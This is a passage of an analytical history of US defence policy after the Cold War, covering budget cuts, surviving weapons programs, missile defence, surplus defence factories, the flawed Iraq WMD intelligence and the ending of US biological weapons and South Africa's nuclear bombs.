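Spending began to decline four years before the Berlin Wall came down, so the end of the Cold War did not cause all of this fall. The total fall was also similar in size to earlier postwar cuts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three Down and One To Go* cites calculations by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that spending fell 43% after the Korean War, 33% after Vietnam and 36% after the Cold War. The United States still faced the Soviet Union after Korea and Vietnam, so losing its main enemy led to about the same reduction as ending a war against a smaller one.

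Comparing the 36% cut after 1985 with cuts after wars is a little unfair, because a wartime budget includes the cost of the fighting, which ends with the war. The United States was at peace in 1985, so the cut had to come from its permanent forces. But it was also slow. Lexington Institute's *What The Last Defense Downturn Tells Us About Military Spending* puts the fall after Vietnam at 30% in eight years, and the fall after the Cold War at 33% in about twelve.

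In 1997, with no superpower to oppose, the United States was spending about as much on defense as it had in the leanest years of the Cold War. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, an article by the political scientists Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Cold War budgets at roughly $250 billion to $400 billion a year in 1995 dollars. Officials who wanted to show how much they had cut could instead cite defense spending as a share of the economy. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary under the first President Bush, liked to say that under his plan defense would take 4% of national output, the lowest share in over 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Cold War spending is a better comparison, because defense's share of output falls whenever the economy grows faster than the budget, however large the forces remain.

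### Four weapons designed in the Cold War

Before the Soviet collapse, the United States began developing the B-2 bomber, the Seawolf submarine, the F-22 fighter and the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The services got fewer of each than they had wanted.

| System | Planned in the 1980s | Built | Main reason before 1991 | Main reason afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
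| B-2 | 132 | 21 | Nuclear attack on the Soviet Union | Conventional bombing in regional wars |
| Seawolf | 29 | 3 | Hunting Soviet submarines | Keeping a shipyard in work |
| F-22 | 750 | 187, plus test aircraft | Defeating new Soviet fighters | Superiority over any air force |
| V-22 | 913 | More than 400 | Carrying marines ashore, among other transport jobs | The same |

Cheney cut the planned B-2 force to 75 in 1990, and Bush later stopped production at 20. The Air Force got a twenty-first by converting a test aircraft. Aspin planned to improve the bomber's ability to drop conventional bombs, and its supporters argued that the country needed more than 20 to fight two regional wars. The existing bombers gained a new role, but the Pentagon was not convinced that it should buy more.

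The Seawolf submarine lost its original purpose almost completely. In 1992 the Bush administration tried to stop after the first one, but Congress paid for a second. Aspin's review then supported a third, largely to keep the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut working until the Navy was ready to order a cheaper design. The decision was defensible because submarine builders have rare skills and the country still needed submarines, but the same argument would have justified whatever the yard was building.

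Aspin used a similar argument for the F-22. He wanted it for "technology dominance" and said that building it and a new Navy fighter at modest rates would preserve production lines for future needs. He also decided that it should be able to attack ground targets from the start, which made a fighter designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft more useful against countries with weak air forces. Cohen later cut the planned number from 438 to 339, saying each aircraft would be more capable. Production ended at 187 after Gates refused to buy more in 2009.

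The V-22 is the best example of Congress overruling the Pentagon. Cheney tried to cancel it from 1989 because he thought helicopters could do the job for less, but Congress kept funding it, with strong support from the Marine Corps and from legislators from the states where it would be built. Aspin's review, which also considered the aircraft's value to industry, estimated that the United States would keep more than half of the world helicopter market if it built both the V-22 and a new Army helicopter, but only 40% if it built neither.

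The V-22 is weak evidence that weapons programs outlast the threats that justified them, because the Marines never wanted it mainly for fighting the Soviet Union. They wanted to replace old helicopters that were wearing out. Of the four systems, the V-22 also came closest to the number planned. The three designed to fight Soviet forces ended at a quarter of the plan or less, so the threat strongly affected how many weapons the country bought, even if it did not decide whether a program survived.

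A program's stage of development also mattered. In 1993 Aspin had to choose among four new combat aircraft that together would have cost almost $320 billion. He kept the F-22 and the Navy fighter and cancelled the other two. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Region's Aerospace Sector Spared in Defense Review*, the cancelled aircraft were at such an early stage that no company or region lost many jobs. This is consistent with constituencies protecting programs, but also with officials correctly considering only the remaining cost of each program. Aspin's analysts had found that options of similar cost were about equally effective, so military value gave him little basis for choosing among them.

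### Running out of villains

In January 1990 Aspin, then a leading member of Congress on defence, said the military was "looking for a mission". General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already started work on one. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998), by the defence analyst Michael Klare, describes how Powell took an outline to Bush on 15 November 1989, less than a week after the Berlin Wall opened. Powell proposed planning for wars against strong regional powers instead of a global war with the Soviet Union, and cutting active forces from 2.1 million people to 1.6 million, a level he called the Base Force.

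According to an official Joint Chiefs history quoted by Klare, Powell was in a hurry because he believed that Congress and the White House budget office would impose reductions if the military did not plan its own. By April 1990 the Army's chief of staff was warning about developing countries with tanks, missiles and chemical weapons. Bush announced the new strategy on 2 August, a few hours after Iraq began invading Kuwait.

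The dates show that the speech was not a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, as many commentators assumed. Powell proposed regional wars as a new rationale for American forces when he expected to lose the Soviet one. But Iraq did have a large army, and it attacked Kuwait within nine months of Powell's first presentation. Klare himself calls the Army chief's article clairvoyant. A government trying to anticipate the next threat could have reached the same conclusion without any wish to protect its forces from cuts.

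The victory over Iraq then removed the strongest of the new enemies. In April 1991 Powell told the *Army Times*, "I'm running out of demons. I'm running out of villains." He said he was down to Fidel Castro of Cuba and Kim Il Sung of North Korea. The Seattle Times' *Powell* (1991) shows that he meant this as an argument for a smaller budget, not as a complaint. He wanted to reassure people that the administration could safely cut spending by 3% a year for five years, and added that he would be very surprised to see another Iraq. Some analysts replied that, if he was right, the country could cut much more.

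### Rogue states and two wars

Officials came to call the new enemies "rogue states". These were usually Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, all hostile to the United States and suspected of wanting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Aspin asked in his review for enough forces to win two major wars against such countries "nearly simultaneously". He argued that an aggressor might otherwise take advantage of an American war elsewhere, and that the larger force would be a hedge against a single enemy that proved stronger than expected.

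Both reasons are precautionary, and the first is hard to dismiss. A country that can fight only one war has nothing left to deter a second enemy once that war starts. The case was weaker in its assumptions about enemy forces. The review assumed an opponent with 400,000 to 750,000 troops, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft, roughly what Iraq had in 1990. By 1998, according to MERIP, Iraq had about a third of that. The requirement stayed high because it was based on Iraq's forces before its defeat. Only North Korea came close to the assumed numbers, and most experts thought its equipment much worse than South Korea's.

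The way Aspin settled on the two-war standard also suggests that the danger was not the only consideration. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he and Clinton had announced their spending cuts before studying how the cuts would affect the forces. The first analysis called for more forces than the budget could pay for. Aspin therefore proposed to win one war while only holding the enemy back in the other. After critics attacked this, he promised to win both. The Los Angeles Times (1993) found his recommendations "remarkably similar" to Powell's Base Force, although Aspin had cut the Army from 12 active divisions to 10. Liberal critics told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the two-war standard was left over from the Cold War.

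The rogue-state rationale seems to have limited the cuts to the American military without stopping them. The budget and the forces continued to shrink throughout the years when the rationale was most popular, and Cohen kept the two-war standard in 1997 while cutting troops again. Klare gives the rationale too much credit when he judges it a great success for the Pentagon on the grounds that it ended talk of a large "peace dividend".

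### Missile defence and its changing enemies

Missile defence has had more enemies than any other American program. When President Reagan started the effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States. The program has since changed its name and design several times:

| Program | Period | Enemy its sponsors named |
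|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–91 | The Soviet Union |
| Global Protection Against Limited Strikes | 1991–93 | Whoever might launch a few missiles, including by accident |
| Theater and national missile defence | 1993–2001 | Regional powers such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Interceptors in Alaska and California | In service from 2004 | Mainly North Korea, and possibly Iran |
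| Golden Dome | From 2025 | Russia and China as well as smaller enemies |

After ten years and $30 billion, Aspin wrote, most experts agreed that the country was far from an effective defence against a large attack, and the main threat had "drastically declined". He thought a deliberate Russian or Chinese attack highly unlikely, and an accidental launch unlikely too. No other hostile country could yet hit the United States with a ballistic missile, and probably none would be able to for several years.

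Aspin kept the missile defense program but changed it to suit the threat he described. The Bush administration had planned to spend $39 billion on missile defense between 1995 and 1999. Aspin reduced this to $18 billion and gave two-thirds of it to theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles such as those Iraq had fired in the Gulf War. To defend the United States itself, he kept only a research program as a hedge, at about $600 million a year.

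This is close to what the prudential explanation predicts, and the hedge looks sensible in hindsight. The full program that Aspin rejected could have been ready by 2004, in case a country such as Libya, Iraq or North Korea had a long-range missile by then, but none of them did. Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, the invasion that year ended Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017.

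By 1997 the Clinton administration and Congress had agreed to develop a national missile defence quickly enough to allow a decision in 2000 on whether to deploy it, though Defense Secretary William Cohen warned of high technical risk. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow, which limited missile defences, and the first interceptors were installed in Alaskan silos in 2004. They were meant to stop a handful of North Korean warheads and could not have stopped a Russian attack.

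In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, which he soon renamed Golden Dome. His order covered attacks by major powers as well as rogue states, so missile defence was again supposed to deal with Moscow's missiles, as it had been under Reagan more than forty years earlier. The order also revived plans for space-based interceptors, which the Reagan administration had pursued and Aspin's plan had left out. In May Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. The Pentagon was still developing it in 2026.

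Missile defence had a lasting second purpose, protection against missiles whoever owned them, but its budget also responded to the danger, at least in the 1990s. In his 1983 speech, Reagan looked forward to making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a goal that did not depend on which country had them. Someone who thinks a government should never leave its people exposed to missiles will want a defence for as long as anyone has missiles. But each new enemy was also a real country that had missiles or was interested in getting them, and the program shrank sharply when the largest threat receded. There is therefore only some support for the idea, suggested by the changing list of enemies, that supporters wanted the weapon first and looked for a threat afterwards.

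### Surplus tanks and open factories

Sapolsky and Gholz made the most detailed case that the United States had kept too many weapons. In their 1997 article they counted 16,000 main battle tanks, including 8,000 modern M-1s. The Army's six heavy divisions each needed at most 300 tanks, and the Marines needed about one division's worth, for a total of 2,100. Many tanks would remain even after the military supplied the National Guard and the reserves, stored tanks abroad and replaced battle losses. They also counted 7,500 frontline fighters, while the Air Force fielded only about 2,000. This comparison exaggerates the surplus because the Navy and the Marines also fly fighters, but neither tanks nor fighters were scarce.

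The factories that made these weapons nevertheless stayed open. In 1993 William Perry, then Aspin's deputy, told defence executives at a dinner that the Pentagon could no longer support them all. The executives later called it the "Last Supper", and a wave of mergers followed. Commercial companies usually close duplicate factories when they merge, but Lockheed Martin kept all three of its aircraft lines, in California, Texas and Georgia. Northrop, Grumman and Vought also kept all nine of their aircraft-structure plants open after they combined. Sapolsky and Gholz reported in *The Defense Monopoly* that no weapon assembly line had closed since the dinner. Eight military aircraft lines, six private yards for large warships and five helicopter lines had all survived, though most produced more slowly.

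Sapolsky and Gholz argue that the end of a threat strengthens political support for a weapons program even as it removes the program's purpose. Kurth had argued that the government gave out contracts to keep production lines busy even during the Cold War. Sapolsky and Gholz reply that companies regularly left the business in those years if they disappointed the armed services. Curtiss-Wright, the second-largest American manufacturer in 1945, nearly disappeared after the Air Force and the Navy tired of its demands for subsidies. Three other firms stopped making military aircraft in the 1980s, when money was plentiful. In Sapolsky and Gholz's account, legislators hesitated to overrule generals about what the country needed to survive while the Soviet threat lasted. Once the threat was gone, a mistake no longer seemed dangerous, and legislators could vote for local jobs.

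The theory fits the Seawolf and the V-22 well. It also fits Congress's 1996 decision to give the Newport News shipyard in Virginia a submarine contract over the Navy's objections. The Navy had wanted to save money by building all its submarines at Electric Boat. Congress later had the two yards share the work on the Virginia class, with each building parts of every submarine.

This explanation fits the F-22 less well, since production ended despite strong support in Congress and without a new superpower threat. Its manufacturer had the F-35 to build by then, which may have made the loss easier to absorb. A count of open production lines also doesn't show how little some of them built. In 1995, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality* criticized an 89% fall in purchases of military aircraft since 1980. Sapolsky and Gholz would agree that purchases had fallen, and say that this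 made the open factories even more wasteful, because a nearly idle plant still has to pay for its buildings and managers.

*Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (Gholz and Sapolsky 1999) disputed the view that the cuts after the Cold War had been harsh, calling them the gentlest the country had known. It blamed the surplus in the defense industry on Congress's "pork barrel instincts." Its evidence for the gentleness of the cuts was that government contracts still supported 2.1 million private workers, 400,000 more than in 1976, when Cold War spending was at its lowest. The number of jobs is a reasonable measure of the constituency for defense spending, but a poor measure of military strength. Measured by the percentage cut from the budget, the reduction after Vietnam was slightly gentler.

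### Paying people to stop

Sapolsky and Gholz accepted that workers and towns would fight closures, so they proposed that the government buy out the companies' unneeded plants, compensate the workers and help the surrounding communities. The government was already offering its own civilian employees $25,000 to leave. Offering the same to 400,000 contractor employees would cost $10 billion, less than a quarter of the 1997 procurement budget, though the firms and towns would need money as well. This would be a one-time expense, whereas keeping an unneeded factory open costs money every year. Even paying workers their full salaries to do nothing would save the cost of materials and overheads.

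Sapolsky and Gholz called their second step a "private arsenal system". Companies made most of their profits from long production runs, which gave them a strong reason to lobby for orders. If the government paid a fair return on research and prototypes alone, they could stay in business without building weapons that nobody needed. Sapolsky and Gholz pointed to the American submarine service after the First World War. It built no new boats for ten years, let one of its two private builders close and worked on designs that led to the successful submarines of the Second World War. As a third step, they wanted the government to reconsider its policy of keeping at least two suppliers of each kind of weapon.

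Their proposal deals directly with the constituency, but voters may see payments to defence contractors as a gift to rich companies, whereas even an unnecessary contract produces a ship. Congress nearly stopped the Pentagon from paying even the much smaller costs of closing plants after mergers. The plan could also encourage companies to keep surplus factories open until somebody offered to buy them.

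### What the country later needed

Defenders of the decisions made in the 1990s can point out that powerful rivals did return, and that a country that had bought out its shipyards and aircraft factories in 1997 would have regretted it. In 1998 Klare thought it too early to tell what would replace the rogue states in American planning, but he suggested either a role as global policeman or a "peer competitor", meaning another major military power. He thought a peer competitor would be a useful rationale for keeping large, high-tech forces, but saw many obstacles to China or Russia becoming one within 20 years. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy made competition with China and Russia its first priority, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

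Whether the government should close an unneeded production line depends on how long the threat stays away. Suppose the line costs $0.5 billion a year to keep open, $1 billion to close and $5 billion to rebuild. If the enemy returns after 8 years, keeping the line costs $4 billion, while closing and rebuilding it costs $6 billion. The two choices cost the same after 12 years, and after 20 years keeping the line costs $10 billion. Russia seized Crimea 17 years after Sapolsky and Gholz published their proposal, so on these figures closing the line would have been cheaper. But this comparison leaves out the delay, since a country may have to wait years for a rebuilt shipyard while its rival is already at sea.

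These weapons have a mixed record. The B-2 was valuable in June 2025, when it dropped the largest American conventional bombs on Iran's buried nuclear sites, which no other bomber in service could have done. But Iran is a regional power, and the Air Force is now buying a new stealth bomber with China in mind. The F-22 remains among the best fighters in the world. The government ended the program, but the plane was closer to what it later wanted than many of the weapons it kept buying. After Russia and China had become serious rivals, the Air Force looked into building more F-22s, but decided in 2017 that restarting production would cost too much.

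Submarines are the defenders' best example. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025) lists them with munitions and aircraft among the things the Pentagon now struggles to buy on time, at a reasonable price or at all. The Navy has been ordering two Virginia-class submarines a year, but the two yards together have been delivering fewer, and the Hoover Institution's *The Defense Industrial Base* argues that they need new investment. If Congress had let the Navy concentrate the work at Electric Boat, the shortage would probably be worse. Legislators who wanted jobs in Virginia preserved a second yard that the country later needed, even though the Navy had told them it was unnecessary.

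Munitions are the critics' best example. Gholz and Sapolsky excluded bomb and bullet plants from their count of surviving production lines, because these plants have a different political relationship with the government from those that build aircraft, ships and tanks. In 1999 they noted that satellite-guided bombs had run short during the war over Kosovo, and argued that spending to keep older production lines open had worsened such shortages. After 2022 the United States had to rush to make more artillery shells for Ukraine, while it still had thousands of tanks in storage.

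Some critics now blame the mergers of the 1990s for the country's inability to increase production quickly. Mullins thinks they exaggerate, because the industry was already consolidating under pressure from foreign competition and smaller budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* reported in 1998 that industry and Pentagon leaders thought the age of long wars of attrition was over, and saw no need to pay for the ability to suddenly build many more fighters and warships. Military planners kept the factories open at low rates but chose not to prepare for a war that would require full production.

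## Iraq and a belief that outlived the weapons

In the 1990s, American officials cited the missiles of Iraq and other rogue states to justify missile defence. By the middle of that decade, Iraq had no nuclear program and no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Hardly anyone abroad believed this, and even in Baghdad few people knew the details. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, published its report in 2005. *Case Study*, the report's chapter on Iraq, says that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop work and destroy weapons.

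In September 2002, while Washington debated military action, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a national intelligence estimate. The agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. The table compares the main judgements of that estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), with what the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion.

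| | Estimate of October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007–09 | Program ended in 1991, with no attempt to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agents | Undeclared weapons destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories, and most of its program was larger than before 1991 | Weapons destroyed in 1991–92; last production plant demolished in 1996; no mobile factories |

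The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that could fly further than the United Nations allowed, but they were right about little else. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many important parts of the programs, but blamed Iraqi concealment. They also judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect some of what Iraq was doing.

### How disarming looked like hiding

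The agencies had some reason to think so. In November 1990 they had seen no coordinated Iraqi effort to build a nuclear weapon, so they did not expect one before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed a large program that had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought.

Iraq then got rid of its weapons in a way nobody could check. The CIA reviewed its own mistakes in *Misreading Intentions*, a January 2006 paper that the National Security Archive (2012) eventually got declassified. In passages that Time reprinted, the CIA says inspections were more intrusive than Iraq's leaders had expected. The leaders seem to have panicked, secretly destroying much of what they had not declared and eliminating the evidence.

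Suppose a country destroys 40 bombs in the desert at night and keeps no records. Inspectors who later dig up the site may find the remains of 30. They cannot tell whether the country destroyed the other ten somewhere else, kept them or never had them.

When Iraq later told the truth, it made matters worse. In 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. That August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs, defected. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it handed over many documents. American analysts had thought Iraq might have made as much as 1,000 litres of biological agents before the Gulf War, but it now admitted to having made 30,165.

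According to *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), the CIA later conceded that Iraq had been telling mostly the truth from late 1995. At the time, analysts took Iraq's admissions as further proof of how much it could hide. As in the earlier updating example, an empty search is weak evidence that no program exists if searches usually miss real ones, and searches in Iraq had by then missed real programs twice.

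For several years, the agencies' claims about the nuclear program went little beyond what they knew. A joint assessment in October 1997 found no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the program, and another in December 2000 reported no sign of major steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) considers the pre-2002 nuclear and missile assessments generally accurate, though it thinks the agencies overestimated the chemical and biological weapons. Iraq's record of lying was much the same in 2002 as in 2000, so it cannot explain why the agencies became so much more certain.

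### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

The WMD Commission found that the Energy Department had a much stronger case. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq also wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, when it would have needed only 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. No country seeking a bomb had ever run a plant with 100,000 centrifuges.

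The CIA could have checked whether the tubes were for rockets by getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested this, but in early September 2002 the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. It treated evidence for rockets as evidence that Iraq was lying about centrifuges, so nothing Iraq said or showed could count against the theory. Team B had nearly made the same error about Soviet submarine detection.

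Some of the evidence was puzzling. Iraq insisted on very precise tubes from abroad while accepting rougher ones from its own factories for the same rocket. The Iraq Survey Group eventually attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications to look effective. An American analyst could hardly have guessed that. But the main question was whether the tubes fitted a known rocket, and anyone with a copy of Iraq's declaration could have answered it.

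### Curveball

The agencies relied mainly on one man for their intelligence on biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer known as Curveball who was handled by German intelligence. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports, which described mobile units for making biological agents. The agencies had said before he appeared that Iraq could have biological weapons, and by October 2002 they said that it had them.

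The Germans would not let the Americans question the Iraqi defector known as Curveball. They also refused to certify his information, according to the National Security Archive, and only one American official had met him. That official was troubled to find him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, which the Germans had said he did not speak. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check his story because it considered this the analysts' job.

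The analysts noticed that images of the site he described showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. They speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence.

Much of the evidence against Iraq was less independent than it looked. Three other sources seemed to confirm the story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. The agency never recalled his report, which was included in the estimate. The WMD Commission also criticises the president's daily briefing, in which several items from a single source could look like confirmation from different sources.

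### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Saddam's government had no good way to show that it had nothing left to hide. Admitting more about its past weapons would reveal that it had lied before and make the lifting of sanctions less likely, while continued denial would leave both the suspicion and the sanctions in place. For example, Iraq's admissions in 1995 were largely true, but they made analysts trust it less.

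Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, he ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995, but they continued to act as if they had something to hide. A scientist who had been ordered to hide papers might well hesitate when ordered to produce them. By 2002, in Braut-Hegghammer's account, any new admission would also have strengthened the American case for war.

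Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, puts more of the blame on Washington, contending that the chief obstacle was Baghdad's doubt that the United States would ever lift sanctions, whatever Iraq did. Baghdad had grounds for this doubt because in October 1998 President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which committed the United States to supporting Saddam's opponents. Saddam had little to gain from proving that he had disarmed if the United States wanted him gone anyway.

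A more familiar explanation is that Saddam wanted others to be unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In the simple version given in StrategyPage's *How Saddam Fooled Everyone, Including Himself* (2006), he believed Iran would attack if it knew he had none. Saddam gave this some support after his capture, when he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. But David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, thought Saddam expected Israel or the United States to deal with Iran, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*.

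Fear of Iran may help explain why Iraq kept inspectors out from 1998 to 2002. It is a poor explanation for the final months, when Iraq let them back in and kept insisting that it had no weapons, because a government that is bluffing about having weapons does not usually let inspectors check. The cheater's dilemma fits a government that denied having weapons and still looked guilty, and it does not require Saddam to have planned the result.

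### Honest error or political pressure

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the analysts' conclusion was wrong but understandable, because hidden weapons fit Saddam's past conduct better than the alternatives did. He believed better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. He also observed that even accurate information loses some of its value once people know that deception is possible.

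The dates partly support him. Curveball's claims began to change the biological assessments in 2000, under Clinton, and the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges soon after learning of them in 2001. Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons. The WMD Commission reports that analysts universally denied skewing their judgements under political pressure, and it blames poor information and poor analysis instead.

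Such denials are weak evidence, since an analyst who bent to pressure would have good reason to hide it. Analysts can also feel pressure that nobody deliberately applies. The Energy Department rejected the main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program but still agreed that it had, for reasons other agencies found hard to follow. The department's analyst maintained that nobody had pressured it, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". Agencies were able to disagree, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did when it said that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case.

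The critics' strongest evidence concerns what the public heard rather than what the agencies believed. In a second analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate with the published version and found that the latter omitted "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, which presented opinions as facts. A British government memo from the summer of 2002, quoted by the National Security Archive, recorded that Washington saw military action as inevitable and that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

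That memo predates the request for the estimate, so the estimate can hardly be why American leaders turned towards war. Historians disagree about the reason. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the weapons were a justification for a policy with another purpose, and better intelligence would have made the war harder to sell, but American leaders would still have wanted it.

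Jervis's defence is more convincing for the general suspicion than for the particular claims. In 2002 it was reasonable to think that Saddam had probably kept something, but much less reasonable to be highly confident of it when nobody had checked the best witness and the best physical evidence matched a rocket.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and within about four months had discredited much of the nuclear case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also immediately recognized as forgeries documents that supposedly showed Niger selling uranium to Iraq. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received copies in October, but the CIA had not examined them critically. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the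 Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

These findings should have counted for more than a search that found nothing, because the inspectors had shown that two pieces of the original evidence were worthless or nearly so. Yet the CIA kept describing the tubes as centrifuge parts until the invasion, and two years later it still had not published a reassessment.

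Chemical and biological weapons were harder to rule out, because they are easier to hide than a uranium plant and Iraq could not document what it had destroyed. Hans Blix, who led the search for them, told the Security Council on the same day that he needed months, but the invasion began on 20 March. He also faced a sceptical audience. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) cites press reports of American smears against the inspectors from as early as November 2002.

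Even occupying Iraq did not quickly settle whether it still had banned weapons. In May 2003 the CIA announced that two captured trailers were probably mobile biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004. That October Charles Duelfer, Kay's successor, told senators that he did not believe any weapons remained but could not entirely rule it out, according to RFE/RL. He could question the scientists and search the country at will, so no inspector working under Saddam could have been more certain.

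Iraq gave up its weapons and got almost nothing in return, because the end of a threat can change a rival's policy only if the rival can confirm it. UN inspectors could confirm the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant, because they supervised it in 1996. If Iraq had destroyed its other weapons under the same supervision in 1991, the inspectors would have had far fewer gaps to explain. Iraq would also have needed to know in advance how much proof would be enough, and to believe that sanctions would end once it provided that proof.

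## Programs that were ended and what made it possible

Saddam's government destroyed most of its weapons in secret after losing a war. Other governments had more choice in ending their weapons programs, and some ended them while the enemy used to justify them was still armed. The programs they ended included finished arsenals, half-developed missiles and an aircraft that had never flown.

### Nixon and the germ weapons

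The review that ended the American biological weapons program began inside the Pentagon. In the spring of 1969, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, recommended an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took up the idea, and the White House ordered a study. Laird reminded a subordinate that he had asked for the review and was "most interested in it".

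The Pentagon's contribution was late, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. By then American diplomats at the United Nations needed a position, because the General Assembly was discussing Soviet proposals for a ban. The National Security Council considered a 51-page report on 18 November. A week later, after meeting the leaders of the House and Senate, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and asked the Senate to support his decisions (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

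Much of the public pressure on the government concerned chemical weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve agent, and critics objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it combined two separate programs. Nixon made dropping the term the first item of his formal decision, according to the text published by the State Department.

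Separating the biological and chemical weapons programs allowed Nixon to end the first and keep the second. He renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stock for retaliation. The president, the review and the Soviet enemy were the same for both programs, so they cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that chemical weapons had a recognised military purpose, deterring a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, and the United States kept some in Germany. Biological weapons took days to work, depended on the weather and might infect the side that used them. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep a biological capability, but they had no comparable plan for using it.

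Nuclear weapons also provided a substitute for germ weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet germ attack as well as anything could, American germ weapons prevented almost no further harm. The prudential rule then gave little reason to keep them, even if the Soviets certainly had their own. Nixon therefore did not need to base his decision on what the Soviets did.

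Continuing the program also risked helping other countries develop biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, argued that these weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A government that could never afford a uranium plant might be able to grow bacteria using what it learned from American research, and the United States would then have helped to erode its own advantage. Other countries might have learned the same things without American help, and Moscow, as Zilinskas puts it, did "essentially the opposite" of what Nixon did. But if the weapons added little to American security, the expansion of the Soviet program did not make them more useful.

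Past spending did not save the program either. The effort had "finally reached fruition after 25 years", according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis. Nixon gave up weapons that already worked. It was still unsettled whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and newspapers reported a dispute over whether they counted as chemical or biological. If they were chemical, some of the work could have continued under another name. In February 1970 Nixon included them in the ban.

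### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. When F. W. de Klerk became president on 14 September 1989, the country had six bombs and an unfinished seventh. According to *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004), he appointed a committee within two weeks to consider whether to keep the bombs and whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. By November the committee had advised scrapping the bombs. The government shut its enrichment plant in February 1990 and began dismantling the bombs that July. It joined the treaty on 10 July 1991, a few days after it finished dismantling them.

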